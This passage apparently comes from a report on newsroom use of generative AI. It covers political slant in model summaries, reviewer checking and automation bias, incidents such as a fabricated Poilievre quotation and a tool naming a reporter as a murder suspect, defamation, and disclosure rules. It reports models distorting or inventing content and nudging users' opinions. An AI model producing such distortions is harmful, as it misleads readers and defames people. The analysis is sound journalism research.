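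The point about praise can't explain the asymmetry by itself. If it did, articles favourable to Democrats would also have lost much more than articles critical of them, but the two figures are nearly equal. The point about side themes must therefore explain much of the asymmetry, and it relies on a reading of 20 articles. Xia and colleagues say only that it explains the asymmetry at least partially.

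Microsoft's Edge may have a real bias. It made 53 percent of right-leaning articles more neutral, compared with 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Chrome and Comet did not show this difference. Edge usually opened by promising a "clear, concise" summary, but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6 percent of pro-Republican articles and 1.9 percent of pro-Democratic ones.

Averages across subjects also hide differences in slant. On gender and diversity, 14 percent of neutral articles got left-leaning summaries and 3 percent got right-leaning ones. On immigration, the figures were 10 and 2 percent. On Israel and the Middle East, the drift was to the right, with summaries toning down 45 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones. A newsroom that tests its drafting tool only on elections could easily miss slant in its immigration stories.

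Toning down a text is ordinary editing when it removes an opinion that a news writer should not have given. It becomes distortion when it changes what somebody said, did or found. In an example from Xia and colleagues, Comet's summary described an article as arguing that it was misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge's summary described the same article as discussing whether Trump was responsible and arguing that a criticism oversimplified key facts. Edge still gives the article a position, but a milder one. If the article was as blunt as Comet's summary suggests, Edge understated its argument.

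A draft can also weaken a finding. Suppose an auditor reports that a mayor knew in March that a bridge was unsafe, and the draft states that the audit "raised questions about when the mayor learned of the bridge's condition". No sentence in the draft is false, and a judge scoring it for slant would probably rate it closer to the centre, but it omits the finding that the mayor knew in March. An editor can catch this by comparing the verbs in the draft with those in the source packet, especially strong ones such as "found", "refused", "accused" and "lied".

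Changes in emotion need the same care. When an article expressed anger, the browsers' summaries were less angry than the original in 56.1 percent of cases. Toning it down is an improvement if the anger was the reporter's, but it misreports the event if forty residents shouted at a council and the draft says they "expressed concerns".

A generated text can also preserve the slant of its source and still fail its readers. For *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) collected 14 articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in the September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They had five models write headlines for the articles under 12 versions of the instruction and compared them with the originals. Judged by slant alone, the models did very well, significantly amplifying the original's political lean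 in 3.0 percent of cases and reversing it in 0.2 percent.

But 18.5 percent of the headlines, such as "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets", did not indicate that the claim was false. Llama 4 Maverick left the claim uncorrected in 24.8 percent of its headlines and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 13.8 percent. The 18.5 percent figure is somewhat too high because it includes headlines that never repeated the claim, such as one about the mayor of another Ohio city managing a growing Haitian population. The models also put "Haitian" and similar words into headlines more often than the journalists had. The study covers one story and models from 2025 or earlier, so its rates are probably out of date. The gap between its two results is still useful because it shows that a slant score alone would have passed the headline about Trump renewing his claim.

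### Neutrality by type of request

NewsBench, the benchmark on which GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy, also tests neutrality. The experts whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed concluded that nobody can judge an answer's neutrality without looking at the request. Their rules therefore start by sorting requests into types, such as factual, directed, loaded, normative and open-ended.

The neutral response to a directed request, such as one for a speech in favour of a rent cap, is to write a good speech. If a question has a loaded premise, such as why landlords hate families, the answer should correct the premise without taking the landlords' side. If the question is normative, such as whether the city should cap rents, the answer should balance the main views. No answer should present one-sided framing as nuance. A model judge applies these rules through a flowchart and passes or fails each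 answer. A second flowchart sorts the failures into left-leaning, right-leaning and no clear lean. The full flowcharts are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the exact criteria.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 83.0 percent of the requests, Claude Opus 4.7 on 82.2, GPT-5.5 on 74.8 and Grok 4.3 on 70.1. Wilde and colleagues also publish a ratio showing which way each model's failures went. Claude's is "12.7x left", which describes only its failures and does not mean that most of its answers lean left.

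The ratio covers only the failures, and only those with a direction. Claude failed on 17.8 percent of requests. Even if every one of those failures had leaned one way or the other, the left-leaning ones would come to

17.8 × 12.7 ÷ (12.7 + 1) = 16.5 percent of all answers,

and the right-leaning ones to 1.3 percent. The real shares must be lower, because some failures had no clear lean. Wilde and colleagues don't report how many. The same sum for the other models gives these upper limits.

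| Model | Pass | Published ratio | Left-leaning answers, at most | Right-leaning answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 to 1 left | 14.1% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 to 1 left | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 to 1 left | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 to 1 right | 5.8% | 24.2% |

Claude's ratio is more than twice Gemini's, but by this calculation the two models could differ by as little as two or three answers in a hundred on either side. A ratio can also improve when a model gets worse. If Claude still gave 16.5 left-leaning answers per hundred but its right-leaning answers rose to 10, its ratio would fall to 1.65 to 1 and its pass rate to 73.5 percent. An editor should look at the pass rate first and use the ratio only to learn which kind of failure to watch for.

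The direction of the failures still matters. Three models failed mostly to the left and one mostly to the right, so a newspaper that drafts everything with one of them will make most of its errors in the same direction. Small differences in pass rate don't matter much, since the judge disagreed with the experts' final verdict on about one answer in seven in a separate trial. The neutrality judge ran on an earlier version of Claude, and the direction judge ran on an earlier GPT model. NewsBench tests answers to open requests, some of which experts designed to provoke failures, while a reporter working from a numbered packet gives a model much less room to take sides.

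### Ratings by readers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge slant, so they didn't have to choose a judge. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The raters made 180,126 evaluations by comparing anonymous answers in pairs, which is easier than scoring each one.

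On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies. This agreement is the study's best feature, because a slant that only Republicans noticed could be attributed to their own politics. The perceived lean of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, whose average rating was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second-strongest perceived left lean. A year later, most of the failures NewsBench counted for xAI's Grok 4.3 leaned right. The two tests differ too much to show that xAI's models shifted to the right, but a newsroom shouldn't rely on results for an older version.

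Hall and his colleagues also tried telling the models to take a neutral stance, and people then saw less bias in the answers and thought they were better. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the perceived leftward lean fell most among Republicans. So it is worth adding a sentence to the drafting instruction that asks for neutrality. However, the neutral answers used more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful", and repeatedly calling a subject complex tells readers little about it.

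Readers' ratings measure how a text comes across, and Hall accepts that this can differ from whether it is right. Readers may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. He also says that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and for a newspaper they clearly do. If readers of one party rate a correct report of an election result as slanted, the editor should not change it.

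### Whether slant changes minds

All this testing matters more if slanted text affects the people who read it or write with it. *Can AI Debias the News* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 179 American Republicans saw opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal broadcaster, some in their original wording and some after a model had replaced emotive words with milder ones. The milder wording made no difference to how much they trusted the headlines, whether they thought the headlines told the whole story, or whether they would consider the view presented. In a further experiment, a model reframed the issue itself instead of swapping words, and conservatives rated the headlines higher on all three measures. Liberals did not react against the reframed headlines.

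An editor who only deletes adjectives may therefore do less than she thinks, at least for readers on the other side. Feroz and Kunst also had six models play the readers and predict the results. All six predicted a clear effect from the word swaps, but real people showed none, so a newsroom should not ask a model whether a revision worked.

Experiments on how slanted models affect opinions have mostly used conversations. In *Biased LLMs can influence political decision-making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss policy questions with a model that leaned left, right or neither way. People moved toward the model's position, even when their own party held the opposite one. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 American voters talk with a chatbot about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, yet Biden's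 lead among the voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. A printed article can't answer each reader's objections as a chatbot can, so a slanted article probably has a weaker effect than a slanted conversation. But an article reaches many more people, and its readers expect it to be impartial.

Writing with a slanted model can shift the writer's own views, which is a worry for newsrooms. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant set up to favour one answer. Those people argued for the assistant's side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted the same way. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same shift in later experiments with 2,582 people on other social issues. Most participants did not notice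 that the assistant was biased, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

The participants were not journalists, and a reporter who has sat through a council meeting has firmer views than someone writing a short essay for a researcher. Still, if a model's slant can influence the person using it without her noticing, she is badly placed to find it in the draft. A colleague who did not write the political draft with the model should check it for slant, and should read the packet before the draft.

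## Editing, sign-off and responsibility for errors

A colleague's review of a draft helps only if she has time to check it and can stop it from running. All four Norwegian newsrooms that Reisjå and Løvlie studied had trained their staff and required a person to approve generated content before publication. Beyond that, managers relied on professional habit. *Dagbladet*'s AI manager said that source criticism "should be part of the spinal cord". Despite the approval rule, TV2's election quiz contained errors that the intern who made it had not caught.

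### What a review has to include

The reporter who attended the meeting should check the draft first. But she has worked on the story all day and may read the right meaning into a muddled sentence, so the colleague who checks a political draft for slant should also check that it makes sense. Both need the packet and the recordings.

The newsroom has to schedule time for the review and count it as work. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* warns that restrictions may otherwise only push risky uses of AI out of sight. The reviewer must also be able to reject a draft without the agreement of whoever set the day's target.

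She should leave a record, which can be very short. This one is invented:

> Priya Nair checked the second draft of the Mill Road library article against all five packet items and the recording (34 minutes). She corrected four claims and cut one. Tom Lacey approved it at 16:10.

The last sentence records the *sign-off*, in which a named editor decides to publish the article and takes responsibility for it. On a small paper, one person may do both Nair's and Lacey's jobs. When a reader complains, an editor can use the record to see where to look, and after a few hundred entries can see which kinds of story need the most correcting.

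### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information, which psychologists call *automation bias*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. That last factor is one argument for putting names in the record.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check figures they believe an AI produced. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly from an AI, and asked them to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted mistakes in some of them. The workers caught 82 percent of the figures with slips such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the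 wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that did not fit the definitions printed on the screen.

A reviewer of a news draft will probably notice a wrong date, but she may approve a sentence that treats a council committee's recommendation as a final decision unless she knows how the council works.

Workers who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one wrong. They flagged fewer errors than the others but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It still makes sense to let a reviewer reject a sentence with one click and leave the rewriting until later.

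The experiment had no group that checked the same figures without the AI label, so it can't separate misses caused by trust in a machine from misses caused by the difficulty of the task. The workers also had no stake in emissions data. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs.

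The little evidence from journalism is less reassuring. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned news articles into short videos, mostly with a tool that drafted scripts. An editor reviewed every video and traced 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the tool. The students had filmed themselves speaking these lines, so they can't have just skimmed them. One script attributed information to "a little bird". When asked why they had kept such phrases, the students typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists in a shorter study also accepted poor suggestions.

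The students used the tool for 20 of their 26 videos, which is about the same as the share of problems traced to it, so the tally doesn't show that the tool made the videos worse. It does show that trained people let through lines they would probably not have written. Wang and colleagues suggest that the journalists deferred to the tool because making videos was new to them. If so, a political reporter should be less likely to miss an error about a council vote than a general editor reading the same draft.

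Reviewers may also check less when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reviewers were apparently language models. Some were told the drafter's true error rate, 30 percent, and others were told it was 3 percent. In 29 of the misinformed group's 40 reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of that group's briefs. The informed reviewers always looked things up and let no wrong figures through. People may behave differently, but an editor who tells her staff that a new tool rarely makes mistakes risks the same effect.

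Better models also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures had one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. A newsroom can keep its reviewers alert by planting errors in test drafts that cannot be published. These tests will probably overstate how well reviewers catch real errors, since planted ones can be easier to find.

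### How a quota limits checking

Suppose a reviewer has *T* minutes a day for checking, and each draft has *n* claims that take *c* minutes each. The number of drafts she can check fully is

*q*\* = *T* ÷ (*n* × *c*).

With six hours a day and the council story from earlier, which had 18 claims at two minutes each, she can check 360 ÷ 36 = 10 drafts. If the newsroom sends her *q* drafts, and *q* is more than 10, some claims go unchecked. Let *r* be the share of claims that are false, and suppose, generously, that she never misses a false claim she checks. The number of false claims printed each day is then

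*r* × *n* × (*q* − *q*\*).

The table uses the lowest error rate in NewsBench, 0.85 percent.

| Drafts a day | Minutes per draft | Claims checked | False claims printed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 100% | 0 |
| 15 | 24 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 18 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 12 | 33% | 3.1 |

If a reviewer checks only the first ten of thirty drafts, each of the rest adds as many false claims to the paper as an unreviewed draft, even though all thirty have a reviewer's name in the record. If she instead spreads her time evenly, she has 40 seconds for each claim. Beck's workers spent about 48 seconds on each figure, with the source table on the same screen, and still missed nearly a fifth of the digit errors.

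Reporters who check their own drafts face the same limit. At Cleveland.com's target of four stories a day, checking council stories would take 144 minutes, not counting time spent attending meetings or making phone calls.

Whether hurrying also makes people more credulous is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes experiments in which people under time pressure relied on automation more, and others in which they relied on it less. But hurried reviewers do less work. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, whose research *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites, found that American patent examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more applications as the time allotted to each one fell. A newsroom should therefore work out *q*\* first and set its quota from that.

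### Errors that reached readers

CNET, an American technology site, ran one of the first large trials. From November 2022 it published 77 explainers on personal finance that a model had drafted and editors had reviewed. One stated that $10,000 in a savings account at 3 percent would earn $10,300 in its first year, when the interest would be $300. After outside reporters found errors in January 2023, CNET checked all 77 articles and corrected 41. Some also had phrases close to other publishers' wording, and CNET admitted that either an editor had misused its plagiarism checker or the checker had missed them. Editors had read the drafts, but they did not redo the sums or catch the similar wording.

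During the 2024 Democratic convention and that year's vice-presidential debate, Politico put generated "Live Summaries" near the top of its home page. It also offered subscribers a Report-Builder that turned its journalism into 500-word policy reports. Its union, the PEN Guild, challenged both tools in arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had posted the summaries without human editing, outside its normal content system, and had left factual errors in them uncorrected. He wrote that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

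That is the winning side's account. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reprints in full a statement by Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief, who did not dispute the findings and said they respected the decision. MediaPost described the live tool as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. On either account, Politico had no working check before publication. It also failed at correcting errors, and publishing outside the normal system probably didn't help. In 2026 it agreed to close Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries (The NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The ruling interprets one contract and doesn't bind other newsrooms.

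In March 2025 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*, introduced "Insights", generated notes that add opposing views to opinion pieces. The note on Gustavo Arellano's column about the Ku Klux Klan stated that local histories occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" rather than "an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". News stories often dropped the last four words, which made the note look like a defence of the Klan. In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, *Times* managing editor Hector Becerra complained, with some justification, about the omission, but he also called the note's writing "almost, like, backwards".

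A copy editor would have seen that at once, but the union's vice-chair said that editors did not review the notes before they appeared, Futurism reported. Each note carried a disclaimer that the editorial staff had not created it, according to The Daily Beast. The paper removed the note from Arellano's column but kept Insights on other opinion pieces. Insights also invites false balance, since it supplies another side whether or not the subject has one worth printing.

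On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, calling politicians who had switched parties turncoats. The paper later explained in a note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that a model had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had not searched a transcript for the exact words. According to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a reader did that search the next day and asked her on social media where the quotation came from.

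In the same month, the *Sacramento Bee* used McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent to rewrite its reporting on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence merged the experiences of different women. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the original article's reporters reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. McClatchy's head of local news, Greg Farmer, said the line had been unclear about which of four anonymous witnesses it referred to. The reporters knew who had said what, which may be why they didn't notice. Nobody matched each statement to its speaker during the review, and a fresh reader with the packet would have had a better chance of doing so.

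In January 2026 the *New York Times* ran a book review by a freelancer, Alex Preston, that contained language and details from a *Guardian* review of the same novel. Preston told the paper that an AI tool had put the material into his draft and that he had failed to remove it. The *Times* cut ties with him, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. Checking the draft against the novel would not have caught this, because the borrowed details were presumably correct, but searching the web for a few distinctive sentences might have. News copy carries the same risk, since 18 percent of the texts that journalists gave a chatbot in *Developing Story* were other agencies' articles.

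Sometimes editors fail to check who the author is. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, recounts that the *Mississippi Free Press* published a generated column under the name of a writer who did not exist, and became suspicious only when an invoice arrived under another name. One phone call before publication would probably have been enough to catch this.

### Corrections and press councils

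Readers found both of the *Times*'s errors. A small paper has fewer readers to catch mistakes, so an absence of corrections is weak evidence that its drafts are accurate.

Once somebody finds an error, the editor has to correct it promptly and tell readers what was wrong. The *Times* corrected the Poilievre quotation on 1 May, 16 days after a reader asked about it. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the story had also run in print. The *Bee* deleted its faulty sentence without publishing a correction, an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy, according to CJR. The deletion kept later readers from seeing the error, but people who had already read the sentence were not told that the woman never made the allegation it attributed to her.

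An error from a model should also prompt a search for others. After the Preston case, the *Times* checked Preston's earlier reviews and found no problems, according to its editors' note, which Lee reproduces in *A clear violation*. The equivalent for a drafting tool is to recheck other drafts made with the same instruction or from the same source.

Press councils, which hear complaints about newspapers, judge what a publication printed, whatever tool produced it. In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised an interview with the former racing driver Michael Schumacher in which a chatbot had generated the answers. The German Press Council reprimanded the magazine for misleading readers, and the publisher dismissed the editor and paid Schumacher's family €200,000. In Britain, the Editors' Code requires newspapers to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence,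 and it makes no exception for generated text.

### Defamation

A publisher is generally liable for a false and damaging statement it prints, whoever wrote it. Repeating someone else's libel is usually no defence, so a publisher is unlikely to escape liability by saying that a model wrote the statement.

In US defamation law, much depends on the publisher's fault. A private person usually has to show only that the publisher was negligent, and skipping a check that its own policy requires would be good evidence of that. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a politician has had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts look for evidence that the publisher had serious doubts, which gives publishers an incentive not to check copy, because an editor who never read a sentence had no doubts about it. But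 the Supreme Court has also treated deliberately avoiding the truth as a sign of malice. A plaintiff could argue that a publisher does this if it knows that models invent claims and removes the check anyway. It is uncertain how courts will treat that argument.

Many American states protect newspapers from libel claims when they reprint a reputable news agency's story without reason to doubt it. Text from a model is unlikely to qualify for the same protection, because the companies that sell models tell users to check the output. English law is harder on publishers. A newspaper has to prove that a defamatory statement was true or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing it was in the public interest. It would be difficult to show that this belief was reasonable if nobody had checked the statement.

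The best-known lawsuits over false generated text so far are against AI companies, not newspapers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because, given the product's warnings, a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. A newspaper would struggle to make that argument, because its readers are entitled to take a news report as fact. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a claim against Meta in August 2025 and sued Google that October. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has also sued Google over a generated search summary.

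Publishers' own chatbots may be the harder case. USA Today Co. has added DeeperDive, a tool that summarises its papers' coverage, to their websites. In October 2026 the tool replaced a murder suspect's name with a reporter's, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). American law shields websites from liability for material provided by others, but a summary that a publisher's own tool makes from its own articles doesn't look like somebody else's material.

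### Bylines and control over generated copy

Legal responsibility for errors falls mainly on the publisher, but readers see the journalist's name on the story. For 14 days that included the November 2026 election, journalists at the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Record-Courier* in Ohio withheld their bylines from stories featuring DeeperDive. They also pointed out that USA Today Co.'s own standards require a "human in the loop" before it publishes generated content.

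At McClatchy, a reporter's control over her name depends on her union contract. CapRadio (2026) reported that more than 30 of the *Sacramento Bee*'s 40 journalists had taken a stand over the Content Scaling Agent, and that reporters were withholding their bylines from its output. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) found that the *Centre Daily Times*, which has no union, printed the reporter's name with a note about AI assistance. Kathy Vetter, a McClatchy executive, has said the company will use reporters' names wherever a contract doesn't prevent it. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* worried that keeping their names off generated versions would make them fall behind in page views, which management tracks.

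Withholding a byline lets a reporter refuse responsibility for an article, but it doesn't stop publication or give her any say over the content.

Some contracts go further, including one that *Philadelphia Inquirer* staff ratified by 156 votes to 4 in autumn 2026. It lets them remove their bylines from generated content and requires union members to take part in creating or verifying it, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. Politico's contract had the strongest effect, leading the company to withdraw two products.

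Other managements have resisted putting such rules in contracts. The *New York Times* already forbids generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review, but it has been reluctant to make that rule contractual because the technology is changing. Tyson Evans of ProPublica, whose staff held a one-day strike in April 2026 partly over AI, told CJR that it was too soon to make guarantees that would last several years. That argument is reasonable for particular tools, which may be obsolete within a year. It is much weaker for the principle that a person checks what the newsroom publishes, unless managers expect to abandon that principle.

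It matters more that someone who knows the material can reject a story than whether that person is a reporter or an editor. Editors could fairly reply that newspapers have always rewritten reporters' stories without asking them. The NewsGuild demands that "journalists must have the final say in published work", but editors are journalists too. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) divides editorial authority into the right to decide what appears, the standing to vouch for it, and responsibility for the result. When a company sets the quota, configures the tool and expects approval, the reviewer may be left with only the responsibility.

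When an editor has too many drafts to check properly, her review is a formality that mainly serves to assign blame. Researchers call such an editor a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* argues that whoever requires staff to use AI, configures the system or sets the conditions of review must also answer for errors. A record that names the reviewer should also name the manager who decided how many drafts she had to check that day.

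## Telling readers that a model was used

Readers never see a newsroom's record of who checked a draft, but they may see a *disclosure*, a statement that somebody used a model on the article, and for what. An editor can publish a story without one, put a single line at the top, or add a paragraph explaining what the model did and who checked its work. She can also leave articles unmarked and describe the newsroom's practice on a standing policy page.

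Most American newspapers that publish generated copy seem not to tell readers. Russell and colleagues took 200 articles that their detector had flagged, each from a different paper, and looked for any mention of AI. The author had not disclosed AI use in 193 of the articles, and the publisher had not disclosed it at 188 of the papers. The other 12 papers are probably the 12 whose public policies allow AI under conditions. If so, some of them disclosed it only on a policy page.

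Some of the 193 may have had little to disclose, because the detector also flags articles that are only partly generated. Russell and colleagues think a newspaper should publish a list of which AI uses need no note (such as grammar checks), which need one (such as summaries and heavier rewrites) and which it forbids (such as generating a whole article). Reporters would log their AI use as they wrote. Few of the policies in CNTI's review are nearly this specific.

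### The European rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose when AI has generated or altered text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule became enforceable across the EU on 2 August 2026, as Dent reported in *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (2026). Breaking it can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

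A broad exemption frees publishers from disclosure if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. If the newspaper that covered the Mill Road library were in the EU, its story would need no label, because Priya Nair checked it and Tom Lacey approved it. Summaries that went straight to a home page, as Politico's did in 2024, would need one.

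The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, covers how to comply. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains that publishers who sign it agree to put a label or icon where people will notice it at once, to have policies for human review, and to make sure that somebody holds editorial responsibility. News organisations can claim the exemption by applying the review procedures and professional standards they already have, so very little has changed for an ordinary European newspaper. The Journalism Funders Forum, in *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026), still expects a significant impact because disclosure used to be purely voluntary.

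The case for the exemption depends on how thorough the review is, and readers can't tell how much of a draft the editor checked. A regulator testing a paper's claim to the exemption would presumably ask for records like Nair's.

Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, objects that the law rests on the assumption that human oversight is enough, which readers may not share. She cites interviews held after an experiment, in which 24 of 34 people wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news, though five of the 24 doubted that anyone could enforce such rules. But the interviewers asked about disclosure in general, and someone who wants a rule might still be content with one that exempts articles a person has checked.

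### New York's bill

The United States has no equivalent law. New York came closest in June 2026, when its legislature passed the FAIR News Act with support from both parties. The act would require a conspicuous label on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. According to R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), the label would go at the top of a page, image or video, audio would need a spoken announcement, and the state attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop further violations, and the text published by the New York State Senate would not require proof that anyone had been harmed.

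As of 1 October, Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill. She has until 31 December to decide, and it would take effect 60 days after she signed. She has signed an AI labelling law that requires advertisers to label synthetic performers, but on 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made generative AI systems warn users about inaccuracy. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, quotes her as saying that the vetoed bill "may present constitutional and pragmatic challenges".

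The unions argue that the act is needed because newsroom policies bind nobody. Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, for *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), that publishers can change their guidelines at will. He is right, though a union contract can also bind a publisher, and the government doesn't have to enforce it. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that the act would force a news organisation to carry a label that "adopts the government's preferred messaging". He also worries that a hostile official could use the act's injunctions against critical coverage.

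Even newsrooms that wanted to comply would struggle. The act doesn't define "substantially", and Hilke Schellmann of New York University asked whether using AI to polish grammar or do research would count. The act's one exemption covers content that is eligible for copyright registration, which in America depends on how much of the work a human created. A Cleveland.com story that a model wrote from a reporter's notes and two people checked would be exempt in Europe. In New York, the exemption might depend on how many sentences they had rewritten, because checking facts isn't authorship. R Street Institute, which opposes the act, predicts that editors would label everything to be safe or give up AI. If they labelled everything, readers couldn't use the label to tell which stories relied on AI.

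### What a label does to trust

Most experiments have tested the bluntest label, "AI-generated". In a study published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. People rated headlines with that label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. It occurred because people assumed "AI-generated" meant that a model had done everything without supervision.

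Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found a similar loss of trust with whole articles in an American experiment published in 2025. Readers trusted an article less when it carried the label, but did not think it less accurate or fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about journalism, presumably the readers a newspaper least wants to put off. Listing the article's sources removed most of the loss.

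Disclosing AI use may hurt political news more than other news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label made news posts on any subject seem less credible, but made people less willing to share them only when they were political. In another, people trusted AI-run outlets less than outlets staffed by journalists, and the gap was wider for political outlets than for entertainment ones.

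Prajod and colleagues tested whether a fuller explanation would help. They had ChatGPT produce a lightly edited and a largely generated version of each of six articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, half political and half lifestyle. Forty people read them in three sessions, with each session's articles attributed to a different fictional outlet. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, some people saw one-line notes, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The rest saw a paragraph that listed the model's tasks, said that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, people rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was. They could also spend a token to see the original source, and after each session they chose whether they would subscribe.

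Six people had missed the notes in at least one session, so the researchers left them out. The results for the other 34 were:

| | No note | One line | Detailed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in the outlet (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
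| People who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line note did not measurably lower trust. The detailed note lowered trust only for lifestyle articles, not for political ones. It also seemed to make people less willing to subscribe, most clearly in the session where the articles were largely generated. In that session, only four of the 18 people who had read detailed notes would subscribe, compared with half of everyone in the session without notes. Yet when the researchers showed people both kinds of note, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed one.

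These results are suggestive at best. The groups had 16 and 18 people, mostly aged 25 to 34 and recruited around one campus. Everyone read the articles without notes first, so changes between sessions may partly reflect practice or fatigue. Session order matters most for source checking, because the researchers had told people that their tokens were limited, which gave them a reason to save tokens at the start. Eight people said they had spent one because it was the last article. Interest in the topic was a more common reason for checking than distrust.

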